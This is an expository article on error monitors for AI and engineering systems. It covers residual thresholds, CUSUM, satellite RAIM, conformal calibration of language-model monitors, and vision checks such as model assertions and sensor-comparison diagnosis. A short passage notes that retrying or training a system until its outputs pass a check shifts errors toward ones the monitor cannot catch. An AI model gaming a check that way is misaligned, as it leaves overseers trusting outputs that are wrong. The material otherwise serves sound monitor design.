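Asking an AI system for more output than the task requires helps a monitor catch errors only if the extra output is tied to values the monitor already has. If a vision system reports an object's distance and height but not the angle it fills in the camera's view, any height is compatible with any distance, so the monitor can't use the height to check the distance.

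The monitor needs outside information when the internal relations are not enough to reveal an error. *Satellite Autonomous Clock Fault Monitoring with Inter-Satellite Ranges Using Euclidean Distance Matrices* (2025) checks satellites' clocks by comparing the distances measured between the satellites. If too few satellites are in contact, some clock faults become unobservable, and the study suggests comparing the measured distances with those predicted from the satellites' orbits.

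### Detectable on paper, missed in practice

A fault must be structurally detectable for a monitor to detect it, but structural detectability doesn't guarantee detection. The graph records which quantities are linked, but not how strongly. Some lithium cells keep almost the same voltage over much of their charge, so a monitor can hardly infer charge from voltage even though an equation links them. Zogopoulos Papaliakos and Kyriakopoulos therefore call structural results "best-case", and they give poor sensitivity as one reason not to solve an equation for a particular variable. In *Fault detection and isolation for linear structured systems*, Jia, Trentelman and Camlibel (2020) draw a related distinction between structures in which faults can be detected and isolated for at least one set of numerical values and structures in which this holds for all of them.

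Uncertainty about the system can also hide a small fault, as at the leaking junction. In the wind turbine, an oil leak from a cylinder is structurally detectable because it affects the pressure. But the pressure also depends on how much the oil resists compression, which Dallabona and colleagues take to be uncertain by 40%, so a small leak may go undetected.

One noisy measurement can also hide errors. Tamhane and Mah tested a process unit with two streams in and two out, using one balance for each of three chemicals. No balance was suspicious on its own, as the largest discrepancy was 1.26 standard deviations. A joint test of the same three discrepancies gave a score of 8.46, above the alarm level of 7.82, and a further test pointed to the second and third streams. The meter on the fourth stream was four times as noisy as any other, and its readings entered all three balances. The figures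 suggest that this noise hid the errors until the joint test allowed for it, although Tamhane and Mah's explanation is that the errors in the second and third streams nearly cancelled out.

A small fault is easier to catch if it persists. *Residual Generation Using Physically-Based Grey-Box Recurrent Neural Networks For Engine Fault Diagnosis* (Jung, 2020) describes a running total that adds each residual, subtracts a fixed allowance, and never falls below zero. With an allowance of 0.5, a steady residual of 0.8 adds 0.3 at each step, so the total reaches 3 after ten steps, although 0.8 might never trigger an alarm by itself. An error that leaves no residual adds nothing to the total, however long it lasts.

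Surveyors measure a test's limit by its *minimal detectable bias*, the smallest error the test will catch with a chosen reliability. This bias is infinite for an undetectable error. An error above the limit may still be hard to trace, so *When to Trust the BIM* (2026), which deals with laser positioning inside buildings, uses a separate measure for whether the monitor can identify the fault.

### Which wrong answers an expectation excludes

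Many AI outputs are words or categories, for which there is no matrix H, but the same principle applies. An expectation allows some outputs and excludes others, and a wrong output that it allows is undetectable. Detection power therefore depends on how many wrong answers the expectation excludes and how often the system gives them.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 to give Adam Kalai's birthday as a two-digit day and month, but only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01, all of them wrong. A monitor that checked only whether the answer was a real date would catch none of these, because all three are real dates. If wrong answers were random digits, the same check would catch 96% of them, since only 366 of the 10,000 four-digit combinations are dates. Kalai's birthday is in autumn, and a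 monitor that checked for an autumn date would have caught all three answers, although that check would exclude only about 75% of the wrong dates in the calendar.

Kalai and colleagues offer a theory of why such errors are well-formed. Producing a valid answer is at least as hard as recognizing one, so a model makes errors where it can't learn to distinguish valid statements from false ones. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so a model that has not memorized a date can't tell it from the other 365. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the theory predicts that a model fresh from its initial training will invent at least 20% of birthdays. Later training makes such errors more common if it rewards test scores, because a specific guess such as "September 30" can earn a point, while most tests give no credit for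 "I don't know" or "sometime in autumn".

If this is right, plausibility checks would be least useful for the most fluent systems. A structural expectation is itself a pattern, and a capable model will have learned many of the patterns a designer might think to check. Its remaining errors would mostly be about arbitrary facts and would fit every pattern.

The argument depends on models learning the relevant patterns, which training on examples doesn't ensure. A model learns to produce outputs that resemble its examples, so it may break a constraint it was never taught if the result still looks familiar. An invoice total that is wrong by 10 looks as much like a total as the right one. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The correct answer is 1, and a monitor that counted the letters would have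 caught every error.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested this more systematically in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They wrote 500 everyday questions, each with two options, one of which was tempting but violated a physical, spatial or procedural constraint. For example, someone wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. Hu and colleagues attribute this to a frequent association between short distances and walking, which outweighs the purpose of the trip. DeepSeek chose the impossible option in 36.4% of the questions, Claude in 16.2%, GPT in 8.8% and Gemini in 3.6%.

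So fluent models do break constraints, including obvious ones. But these rates don't measure how often a model's ordinary errors break constraints, because Hu and colleagues designed misleading questions in which every wrong answer broke one. A monitor would also need to encode the fact that washing a car requires the car to be there, and nobody can list all such facts in advance.

The evidence for the two arguments comes from different kinds of constraint. Every example of a date shows its format, and models learn it almost perfectly. Counting letters or relating a method of travel to its purpose requires combining several pieces of information, and a familiar pattern can mislead the model. Checks that recompute something from several parts of an output are therefore likely to catch more errors than checks of features visible at a glance. Neither study measured what share of a model's everyday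 errors would pass a given check. To find out, a designer has to run the check on errors the system has made. Testing it on randomly corrupted outputs could be badly misleading, as it would be for the birthdays.

### What remains after filtering

Suppose a system gives 100 answers, of which 10 are wrong, and a check catches 80% of the wrong ones without any false alarms. It removes 8 answers and lets 92 through, of which 2 are wrong. The error rate has fallen from 10% to 2.2%. In general, if a share p of the outputs is wrong and the detection power is d, the error rate among those that pass is

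p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Running the same check on the 92 answers again removes none of them, because the 2 wrong answers satisfy the expectation every time. The 80% was an average over errors the check always catches and errors it never catches, not the chance of catching any particular error.

A second, different check would reduce the error rate to about 0.4% if it caught 80% of the errors that passed the original check. But a check that catches 80% of all errors may not achieve this, because it might catch the same 8 wrong answers as the original check and add nothing.

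Filtering also changes which errors people encounter. Before the check, 8 of the 10 wrong answers violated the expectation, and a careful reader might have noticed some of them. Every wrong answer that remains after the check has the right structure. Passing the check raises the chance that an answer is correct from 90% to 97.8%, but doesn't prove it correct. Similarly, in their monitor for industrial machines, Mohammadi and colleagues treat a residual below the threshold as "no conclusion" rather than "no fault".

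The benefit can disappear if the system answers the 8 rejected questions again until each answer passes. If it can usually produce the correct answers, the retries will fix most of the errors. If it can't, it may keep generating answers until a wrong one passes. In the worst case, 10 of the 100 answers are still wrong and the check no longer flags any of them. Training a system to pass a check also shifts its errors towards those the check can't catch.

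## Setting the threshold when errors are rare

An error that leaves a residual can still escape, because noise leaves residuals too, and the threshold has to be higher than most of them. At the pipe junction where F1 + F2 = F3, suppose each reported flow has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 litres per second. The variances add up, so the residual has a variance of 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.87. If the noise follows the normal distribution (the bell curve), the choice of threshold has these effects:

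| Threshold | False alarm rate | Power if one flow is wrong by 3 | Power if one flow is wrong by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations (1.73) | 4.6% | 93% | 39% |
| 3 standard deviations (2.60) | 0.27% | 68% | 10% |
| 4 standard deviations (3.46) | 0.006% | 30% | 1% |

Moving the threshold always trades false alarms against missed errors. The designer can reduce both only by making the residual less noisy. Averaging four readings would halve the noise, and an alarm at three standard deviations would then catch a lasting error of 1.5 about 68% of the time.

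### Getting more out of the residuals

A designer who knows what kind of error to expect can do slightly better. Suppose the meter on the first pipe sometimes reads 3 too high. A *likelihood-ratio test* compares how probable the observed residual would be under that error with how probable it would be under none. For normal noise, the logarithm of the ratio is

ln L = (μ/σ²)(r − μ/2)

where r is the residual, μ is the residual the error would cause on its own, and σ² is the variance of the noise. A residual of 1.5 gives a ratio of 1, so it is no evidence either way. A residual of 2 is 7.4 times as probable under the error.

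By a standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same false alarm rate catches that particular error more often. Since the expected error is positive, the monitor can ignore negative residuals and lower its threshold to 2.78 standard deviations. This modestly raises its power, from 68% to 75%, without adding false alarms, but the monitor then misses errors in the other direction. The designer must also know how residuals are distributed when the output is wrong, and few designers of AI systems do.

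If the size and sign of the error are unknown, the monitor can use whichever error fits the residuals best. With several residuals and normal noise, this leads to the *chi-square test*, which combines them into one number:

T = rᵀS⁻¹r

Here r is the list of residuals, and S describes how much each residual varies and how they vary together. *On the Use of a Signal Quality Index*, a paper on satellite navigation, gives the rule for the threshold. When nothing is wrong, T follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are surplus measurements.

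In the larger pipe network, where F3 also equals F4 + F5, an error of 3 in F3 gives residuals of −3 and 3, and T is 18. With a threshold of 11.8, which keeps the false alarm rate at 0.27%, the joint test catches this error about 82% of the time, compared with 68% for the first relation alone. But an error in F1 affects only the first relation, and the joint test catches it slightly less often than the first relation alone does, 65% of the time, because the second relation adds more noise than evidence.

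The chi-square test assumes normal noise with a mean of zero and a known standard deviation. If the standard deviation were 20% larger than the designer thought, the false alarm rate for a single residual, with the threshold set at three assumed standard deviations, would rise from 0.27% to 1.2%.

### Adding up evidence over time

The running total that Jung described for engine faults is a version of the *cumulative sum test*, or CUSUM. As a formula, it is

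S = max(0, previous S + z − k)

where S is the total, z is the residual in standard deviations and k is the allowance. An alarm follows when S exceeds a limit h. According to TU Berlin's *CUSUM and Change Detection*, each step adds a log-likelihood ratio, and the reset at zero stops old evidence of normal operation from delaying an alarm. The formula for ln L also explains the advice that Bourazas (2026) gives in *Statistical Process Control*, to set k at half the shift the designer wants to detect.

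To see how much time this saves, suppose F1 is permanently 0.87 too high, which is one standard deviation of the residual. An alarm set at three standard deviations goes off on only 2.3% of such readings, so it takes 44 readings on average to catch the error. *Average Run Length (ARL)*, by the statistical software maker SigmaXL, gives an average of 370 readings between false alarms for this test. For a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5, SigmaXL gives an average delay of 10.4 readings and fewer than one false alarm per 430 readings.

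Ten wrong readings may still be too many. For a large error, CUSUM is slower than the simple threshold. It takes a little over two readings on average to catch an error of 3, while the simple threshold takes about 1.5.

CUSUM also assumes that the noise in one reading is independent of the noise in the next, and that the error persists. A vision system that places every object slightly too far to the left has a persistent error, but a chatbot answering unrelated questions usually doesn't. CUSUM could show that the chatbot had begun to make more errors after an update, but not which answers were wrong.

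### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a system produces a million outputs, of which 1,000 are wrong. A monitor with a detection power of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1% raises 900 true alarms. It also raises 9,990 false ones, because 1% of the 999,000 correct outputs set it off. Only 8% of the alarms are real. In general, if a share p of the outputs is wrong, d is the detection power and a is the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

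pd / (pd + (1 − p)a)

Perfect detection would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 8% to 9%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.09% would raise it to 50%. When errors are rare, a designer who wants trustworthy alarms should therefore work on the false alarm rate first. At the junction, if one output in 1,000 had an error of 3, about 2% of alarms would be real with a threshold of two standard deviations, 20% with three and 82% with four. But with a threshold of four, the monitor would miss 70% of the errors.

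Whether it is acceptable for only 8% of alarms to be real errors depends on how much work or harm a false alarm causes. If a person can check each alarm in a minute, finding an error takes about 12 minutes, which is a reasonable effort for a medical record. The same monitor would be useless for emergency braking, and even the person checking records may stop looking carefully after so many false alarms. Nuclear warning is the extreme case, since every alarm of an attack so far has been false.

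A second check on the flagged outputs can remove most of the false alarms. If it had the same two rates as the first check and its mistakes were independent of the first's, it would confirm 810 of the 900 true alarms and only 100 of the 9,990 false ones, so 89% of the remaining alarms would be real. However, the two checks together would miss 190 errors instead of 100.

### Satellite navigation

Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) is a plausibility check that works where errors are very rare. *Testing Continuity and Integrity for Advanced RAIM and Similar Systems* (Blanch, Walter and Liu, 2026) reports that RAIM has supported the horizontal guidance of hundreds of thousands of aircraft since the mid-1990s.

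A GPS receiver estimates its distance from each satellite by timing a signal. It has to solve for four unknowns (its three coordinates and the error in its clock), so *n* satellites give *n* − 4 parity relations. Garmin's *What Is RAIM and How Does It Affect Approach Operations?* (2026) accordingly gives five satellites as the minimum for detecting a fault and six for excluding the faulty satellite. The receiver finds the faulty satellite by leaving out one at a time, as Yang and Shim did with sensors.

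Lee and Van Dyke derive the required detection power in *Analysis Performed in Support of the Ad-Hoc Working Group of RTCA SC-159*. A dangerous position error may go undetected at most once in 10 million hours. Up to three satellites in the constellation may fail without warning each year, and a receiver typically sees eight satellites, so it encounters such a failure about once in 10,000 hours. Dividing the permitted rate by this failure rate gives a missed-detection limit of 1 in 1,000. *Performance Analyses of a RAIM Algorithm for Kalman Filter* uses an even stricter limit for false alarms, 3.33 × 10⁻⁷ per sample, or one in three million.

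At the pipe junction, a false alarm rate this low would require a threshold of 5.1 standard deviations, and the monitor would then catch an error of 3 litres per second only 5% of the time. RAIM can combine this false alarm rate with 99.9% detection because it guarantees detection only for errors above a certain size. To be caught 99.9% of the time, an error has to shift the residual by 8.2 standard deviations, which is 3.1 more than the threshold. At the junction, that would be an error of 7.1 litres per second.

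The counterpart in navigation is the *protection level*, a bound on the position error. If a single faulty satellite pushes the error beyond this bound, the receiver has at least a 99.9% chance of detecting the fault. The bound depends on where the satellites are. Suppose a fault in satellite A moves the calculated position by 10 metres for each standard deviation it adds to the residual, while a fault in satellite B moves it by 40 metres. A shift of 8.2 standard deviations then corresponds to a position error of 82 metres for A and 328 metres for B. Either satellite might fail, so the receiver uses the larger figure.

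The receiver compares this figure with the largest error allowed in the current phase of flight, which is 2 nautical miles en route and 0.3 (556 metres) on approaches that use RAIM. At 328 metres, the check is good enough for the approach. If the satellites moved so that B's figure doubled to 656 metres, RAIM would be unavailable even with every satellite working perfectly. Garmin's manual tells pilots to abandon the approach if RAIM is unavailable when they reach the final stage. So a RAIM receiver can report that it can't check its position well enough, instead of reporting that it has found nothing wrong. A monitor of AI outputs could do the same if its designer knew how large an error could pass undetected.

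Lee and Van Dyke looked for ways to make RAIM available more often. One idea was to require 99.9% detection on average across the satellites instead of for the worst one. This helped very little, because a geometry only 10% to 20% worse than the limit can raise the chance of missing a fault in the worst satellite from 0.1% to about 1%, and there are too few other satellites to bring the average back down. Methods that used past measurements as well as current ones worked against the fault patterns their designers had considered, but could not guarantee detection of others, so Lee and Van Dyke preferred the check that uses only current measurements.

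A false alarm limit also has to cover every test the monitor runs. In *Continuity and Availability Evaluation in Horizontal ARAIM*, Joerger, Racelis and colleagues (2021) set thresholds for a planned successor, Advanced RAIM, by dividing an hourly budget among all the tests and about 360 effectively independent samples. Suppose the budget is one false alarm in 100,000 hours and there are ten tests. Each test on each sample then gets 1/3,600 of the budget, but the threshold rises only from 4.4 to 5.9 standard deviations because the normal distribution has very thin tails.

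Proving that a receiver meets its limits is harder than calculating them. Blanch and colleagues estimate that directly testing the limit of one dangerous, undetected error in 10 million hours would take more than 300 million simulated hours. They reduce this to about 380,000 by simulating only hours that contain a fault. A receiver that just meets the requirement should fail about 32 times and one twice as bad about 63 times; the pass mark is 45. This shortcut requires knowing how often faults occur and what the worst ones look like, which designers of AI monitors rarely know.

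RAIM also assumes that satellites fail separately. In *Determination of Fault Probabilities for ARAIM*, Walter, Blanch and colleagues (2019) state that regulators have certified it for more than 20 years on the assumption that the GPS constellation never fails as a whole. They consider that assumption unacceptable for vertical guidance close to the ground. If the operators used wrong predictions of the Earth's orientation, they explain, every satellite could broadcast data consistent with the same wrong position, and the aircraft would find no residual. Faults can affect many satellites at once in practice. The ARAIM Technical Subgroup's *Milestone 2 Report* (2015) mentions one in April 2014 that affected most of the satellites in GLONASS, the Russian system.

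### Thresholds calibrated from data

The thresholds so far depend on knowing the distribution of the noise. Engineers have decades of measurements for satellites, but nobody has a comparable model for the residuals of a chatbot or a vision system. If the residuals followed the Laplace distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal distribution, a threshold of 5.1 standard deviations would give a false alarm on one correct output in 1,400 instead of one in three million.

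*Conformal* methods avoid this problem by taking the threshold from past outputs. Suppose a designer has 99 outputs known to be correct and wants a false alarm rate of at most 5%. The designer calculates their residuals and sets the threshold at the fifth largest. If a new correct output resembles the others, its residual is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 5% chance of ranking in the top five and raising a false alarm, whatever the shape of the distribution.

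In general, the designer can choose the most sensitive threshold for which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where *n* is the number of correct calibration outputs, *k* is the number of them that raise an alarm, and ε is the acceptable false alarm rate. This is a special case of *conformal risk control*, which can also limit other kinds of loss.

The guarantee requires the new output and the calibration outputs to be *exchangeable*, which *NL2RCtrl (2026)* defines as having a joint probability distribution that stays the same when the cases are reordered. In practice, future cases must not differ systematically from the calibration cases. This condition may fail when users start asking different questions, a developer updates the model, or someone searches for outputs that fool the monitor.

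Even when the condition holds, the guaranteed 5% false alarm rate is only an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have drawn. With 99 outputs, about one set in ten would lead to an actual rate above 8%. A designer who wants to be 95% sure of staying below 5% can allow only one false alarm among the 99 instead of four, so the monitor will detect fewer anomalies. The rate is also an average over all correct outputs. If 2% of them were invoices in an unusual format and every one raised an alarm, the overall rate could still be below 5%.

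Very low false alarm rates require a lot of calibration data. Even with no alarms during calibration, the formula requires 99 correct outputs for a rate of 1%, 999 for 0.1% and about three million for the rate used in RAIM. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies (2026)* points out that such minimum sample sizes are older than language-model monitoring. A similar guarantee for missed errors requires calibrating on wrong outputs, with at least nine needed to limit misses to 10%. If one output in 1,000 is wrong, finding nine means checking about 9,000 outputs.

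A user may care more about the error rate among the outputs that pass. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs? (2026)* describes a way to choose a threshold that limits this rate directly. But the rate depends on how often the system is wrong before filtering, so a guarantee based on easy questions may fail on hard ones, even if the monitor's detection power and false alarm rate stay the same.

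### Results for language-model monitors

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to a language model's text as it is generated. A second model, the verifier, scores the text after each step, and the monitor raises an alarm as soon as one score falls below a threshold. The score is a learned judgement rather than a structural expectation, but the same calibration would work for any residual. Calibrating on whole solutions also accounts for long solutions having more chances to set off a false alarm.

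The main test used competition-style math problems. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025, solved 90% of them, and the older Mistral-7B solved 26%. The verifier was a model trained to judge individual steps of mathematical reasoning. The false alarm rate stayed within the chosen limit on average, as the theory predicts.

Schirmer and colleagues compared this simple threshold with e-valuator, a likelihood-ratio test applied over time. It estimates how much more typical the scores so far are of failed solutions than of successful ones. To keep false alarms to 5%, it raises an alarm when this ratio reaches 20. The limit would hold for solutions of any length if the ratio were exact, but the ratio has to be estimated from data, and this version of e-valuator exceeded its limits of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions. The simple threshold caught nearly as many wrong solutions, and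 did so earlier, after about half the steps.

*A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary that calls the system "CRC Monitor", gives detection rates for a false alarm limit of 20%. The monitor caught about 75% of Haiku's wrong solutions and 80% of Mistral's. If it used its full allowance of false alarms, the results for 1,000 solutions would be:

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
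| Wrong solutions | 100 | 740 |
| True alarms | 75 | 592 |
| False alarms | 180 | 52 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 29% | 92% |
| Share of passed solutions that are wrong | 3% | 42% |

The monitor performs almost equally well on both models by the usual measures, but most of its alarms on the better model are false. For a model that solved 99% of the problems, fewer than 4% of the alarms would be real if the monitor had the same detection and false alarm rates as on Haiku. The false alarm rate therefore needs to fall as the monitored model improves, or people will spend more of their time checking correct outputs.

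Schirmer and colleagues also tested whether a model's own confidence could replace the verifier. They scored each step by the lowest probability that Mistral had assigned to any piece of text in it. At a false alarm limit of about 30%, this score caught around half of the wrong solutions, whereas the verifier caught more than 90%. Flagging 30% of all solutions at random would have caught about 30% of the wrong ones, so the model's confidence contained some information about its errors, but far less than the verifier's scores did.

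Calibrating the threshold can't make up for a poor score. Schirmer and colleagues also monitored conversations for harmful content, and the false alarm rate again stayed within its limit on both datasets. On one, they used a verifier trained on examples from the same dataset, and according to the summary, the monitor caught 99.5% of harmful outputs at a false alarm limit of 20%. The other dataset consisted of people's attempts to provoke harmful replies. There, a general-purpose verifier caught only 32%, compared with the 20% that would have been caught by flagging one conversation in five at random.

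## Checks on machine vision

A vision system may report the position, size, type and speed of every object in view, many times per second. A monitor can compare these reports from one moment to the next and from one sensor to another. Newer detectors have surpassed those used in the experiments from 2020 to 2022, so the error rates are out of date, but the experiments still show how the checks work and which errors the checks miss.

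### Objects that flicker or overlap

*Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan et al., 2020) describes short programs, called model assertions, that check expectations such as that a car will not vanish for a thirtieth of a second and then return. An assertion takes a model's inputs and outputs and returns a score, which is zero when it finds nothing wrong.

Their main test used a detector that draws a box around each vehicle it finds. The detector had learned from still photographs, and Kang and colleagues ran it on video of a street at night with three assertions:

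- *Flicker* raises an alarm when a vehicle disappears and comes back within a set time.
- *Appear* raises an alarm when a vehicle is present only briefly.
- *Multibox* raises an alarm when three boxes overlap heavily. Two boxes can overlap because one car partly hides another, but three in nearly the same place usually mean that the detector has counted one car several times.

A fourth assertion, *agree*, used recordings from self-driving cars with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. It projects the boxes found by the lidar onto the camera image and raises an alarm if the camera's detector has no box in the same place. Each of the four assertions took at most 60 lines of code.

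Kang and colleagues picked 50 alarms at random from each assertion and checked whether the model's output was wrong:

| Assertion | Alarms with a wrong model output |
|---|---|
| Flicker | 48 of 50 |
| Appear | 44 of 50 |
| Multibox | 50 of 50 |
| Agree | 49 of 50 |

The other two flicker alarms and six appear alarms came from errors in the code that links boxes between frames. Both assertions rely on that code to match a car in one frame to the same car in the next, so if the code loses track of the car, the detector seems to have missed it even when it hasn't.

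These figures measure precision, the share of alarms that flag real errors. Kang and colleagues did not count the errors that raised no alarm, so the figures don't measure detection power. The checks must have missed some errors, because flicker and appear can only catch a detector whose outputs are inconsistent across frames. A detector that labels a shadow as a parked car in every frame would trigger neither check.

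Kang and colleagues also examined confident errors. For each of the three video assertions, they ranked the ten highest-confidence errors it caught against all the detector's boxes. Some of these errors had higher confidence than about 94% of the boxes. A monitor that used only confidence would have had to reject nearly all the boxes to stop them. The ranking is less direct for flicker. A missed car has no box and therefore no confidence score, so they used the average score of the boxes in the surrounding frames.

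This proves that simple checks can catch some confident errors, but not that they catch most of them. The ranking includes only the most confident of the errors that were caught, so it would look the same whether the detector had made 30 confident errors or 3,000.

The alarms also helped with training. When the detection of a car flickered, the software could fill in the missing box from its position in neighbouring frames. Kang and colleagues retrained the detector on 1,000 frames corrected this way, 750 of which had triggered the flicker alarm. Its score on a standard accuracy measure rose from 34.4 to 49.9 out of 100, without new human labels.

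### A formal rule for detecting pedestrians

*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) presented a more formal version of such checks, the Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment (FAME). An engineer writes a safety requirement in signal temporal logic, a notation for how measured quantities may change over time, and FAME generates the monitor's code from it. In the paper's experiment, the monitor used less than 0.1% as much computing time as the vision system.

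The requirement applied to any object that the system classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead. While the object stayed in that area, the system had to detect it with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. Yang and Wang tested this requirement on YOLOv4, an object detector from 2020, in a driving simulator. They ran 100 ordinary scenarios with clear visibility and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or street furniture that partly hid the pedestrians.

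The detector failed the requirement in 31 of the difficult runs, and the monitor raised an alarm in 29 of those failures (93.5%). With so few failures, the true detection rate could plausibly lie between 79% and 99%. The monitor raised no false alarms in the 100 ordinary runs, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%.

The 93.5% figure is weaker evidence about confident errors than it seems. Yang and Wang use "silent failure" to mean a confident error, but they counted a run as a failure if it broke the requirement that the monitor was testing. A monitor that applies a requirement correctly should catch nearly every violation of it. The requirement also depends on the detector's confidence, so a drop in confidence is enough to break it. In one example, a mailbox partly hid a pedestrian on the pavement, and the detector's confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames.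 The detector never lost the pedestrian, and a simple confidence cut-off at 0.8 would have flagged the same frames.

In another example, closer to a plausibility check, glare from a low sun made the detector miss a pedestrian for 12 frames. The monitor had been tracking the pedestrian and raised an alarm because someone so close could not have left the area so suddenly. The check relies on the same expectation as Kang and colleagues' flicker assertion and needs no confidence score.

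In both runs that the monitor missed, the detector confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. These are the clearest confident errors that Yang and Wang describe. The rule did not apply to them because it covers only objects that the detector labels as pedestrians. Yang and Wang propose another rule, that the system must not label a real pedestrian as a statue, but a monitor on the road can't check this because it cannot determine which objects are real pedestrians. It would need a rule it can test, such as that statues do not walk.

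An alarm can also be correct but not worth acting on. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) evaluates its monitor by how much it improves safety and how much it reduces the system's availability, because some perception errors are far more dangerous than others. By that standard, an emergency stop for the pedestrian behind the mailbox might count against FAME if the pedestrian was nowhere near the car's path.

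### Comparing sensors to locate the fault

When the agree assertion raises an alarm, either the lidar or the camera may be wrong. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) combines many such comparisons to find out which. Its *diagnostic graph* links each test to the faults that could make it fail, so a fault produces a pattern of failed tests, like the residual patterns in the pipe network.

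They applied it to Apollo, the open-source self-driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo has separate obstacle detectors for lidar, camera and radar, and a fusion module that merges their results. This gives four lists of obstacles, which form six pairs. For each pair, the monitor runs three tests on the area that both lists cover:

- Both lists contain the same number of obstacles.
- Matching obstacles are less than 2.5 metres apart.
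- Matching obstacles have the same label.

Suppose the camera misses a pedestrian who is on the other three lists. The three tests that involve the camera's list fail, and the other three pass. One of the algorithms looks for the smallest set of faults that explains these results, which here is a missed obstacle in the camera's list. Another learns from examples how often each test misses a fault or fails without one, then looks for the most probable set of faults, so it can dismiss a single failed test as a false alarm.

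The number of faults that a monitor can identify with certainty depends on how the tests are connected. Suppose each test compares two values, passes if both are right and fails if exactly one is wrong. If both are wrong, it may pass or fail, because they may be wrong in the same way. With N possible faults, Antonante and colleagues show, using an older result on networks of processors, that the monitor can identify any set of up to κ faults if three conditions hold:

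- κ is at most (N − 1)/2.
- Every value takes part in at least κ tests.
- For every whole number q from 0 to κ − 1, any group of N − 2κ + q values shares tests with more than q values outside the group.

The first condition keeps the faulty values in the minority. When the monitor compares a lidar, a camera and a radar in pairs, N is 3 and κ is 1. If the lidar and the radar miss the same pedestrian, their outputs agree with each other and disagree with the camera's. The same pattern would appear if the camera falsely detected a pedestrian.

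The third condition rules out tests that form isolated clusters. Six detectors in two separate groups of three meet the first two conditions for κ = 2. But two faulty detectors in one group could agree with each other and outvote the third, and no test would connect them to the other group.

For Apollo, κ is 3 under these assumptions. The count includes each detector as well as its output, so a camera that misses a pedestrian has two faults, one in the detector and one in its list. Two detectors that miss the same pedestrian have four faults between them, one more than the guarantee covers. κ would be 5 if every test failed whenever at least one of its values was wrong, and zero if a test could pass when only one value was wrong.

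Apollo's tests can pass in this way. For example, the counts match if the camera misses one obstacle and invents another, although the position test might then fail. Antonante and colleagues made this weakest assumption for the algorithm that looks for the smallest set of faults, so the guarantee did not apply to it. They then measured how well the methods worked in a simulator, using ten difficult scenarios that included an overturned truck, a hidden pedestrian and two turkeys on the road. The table gives the share of possible faults that each method correctly marked as present or absent:

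| Method | All faults | Faults in outputs | Faults in detectors and fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame both lists whenever a test fails | 84.9% | 89.1% | 72.1% |
| Blame the list from the less reliable source | 92.4% | 94.7% | 85.6% |
| Find the smallest set of faults | 91.1% | 93.7% | 83.2% |
| Find the most probable faults | 93.3% | 96.7% | 83.0% |

Choosing the most probable explanation worked best overall, but on 165 test samples it beat a fixed ranking of the sources by only one percentage point. The scores are high partly because most possible faults are absent at any given moment, and marking them as absent counts as correct. Antonante and colleagues report that the method found about 67% of the faults that were present, and that 85% of the faults it named were real.

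When the task was only to detect a fault, not locate it, the simple rule of raising an alarm whenever any test failed was right 89% of the time. The probabilistic method was right 77% of the time, partly because it classified some real failures as false alarms. A designer could use the simple rule to raise the alarm and the probabilistic method to find the cause.

Antonante and colleagues also simulated a scenario outside the original ten, in which a deer crossed the road. The radar detected the deer and the camera did not, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision. The car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. Then the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's. The lidar and the camera both missed it, so their lists matched and the alarm stopped, although the deer was now closer. The alarm resumed when the deer came back into the radar's view.

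For those few metres, comparing the sensors could not reveal the error. A check over time could have, because a deer that was on the road a moment ago is unlikely to have disappeared, and Antonante and colleagues suggest adding one. They repeated the scenario ten times in different light and weather, with no false alarms and an average warning of 7.5 seconds. This is good evidence that comparing sensors can give enough time to stop, but it doesn't show how often that would happen on real roads. In the simulated crossing, the comparison worked only because one of the three sensors had detected the deer.

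### Checks inside the network

These checks have nothing to compare when a classifier returns only a label. Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, looked for redundancy inside the network instead. A neural network processes an image in layers, and an early or middle layer sometimes indicates the right answer even though the last layer gives a wrong one.

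The monitor SelfChecker first records how each layer responds to training images of each category. When a new image arrives, it finds the category that each layer's response most resembles. It usually raises an alarm if at least half of the selected layers match a category other than the network's answer. In one example, a network with three selected layers classified a handwritten 6 as a 1. The first layer's response resembled a 1, but the other two resembled a 6, so a majority vote would flag the answer.

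SelfChecker's expectation comes from the network it is checking, so it is not a plausibility check in the strict sense. It can catch errors that violate no law of geometry or motion, such as mistaking a cat for a dog. But if the network has learned a false pattern that affects most of its layers, those layers will agree on the wrong answer.

Xiao and colleagues tested it on four sets of images with three types of network. On average, it raised an alarm on 60.56% of wrong predictions and 2.04% of correct ones. The results varied considerably, as these four examples show. The last column follows from the other figures:

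| Images | Network's accuracy | Wrong predictions caught | False alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.9% | 74.3% | 0.3% | 73% |
| Clothing | 92.1% | 41.6% | 0.5% | 87% |
| Objects in 10 categories | 80.5% | 61.9% | 2.0% | 88% |
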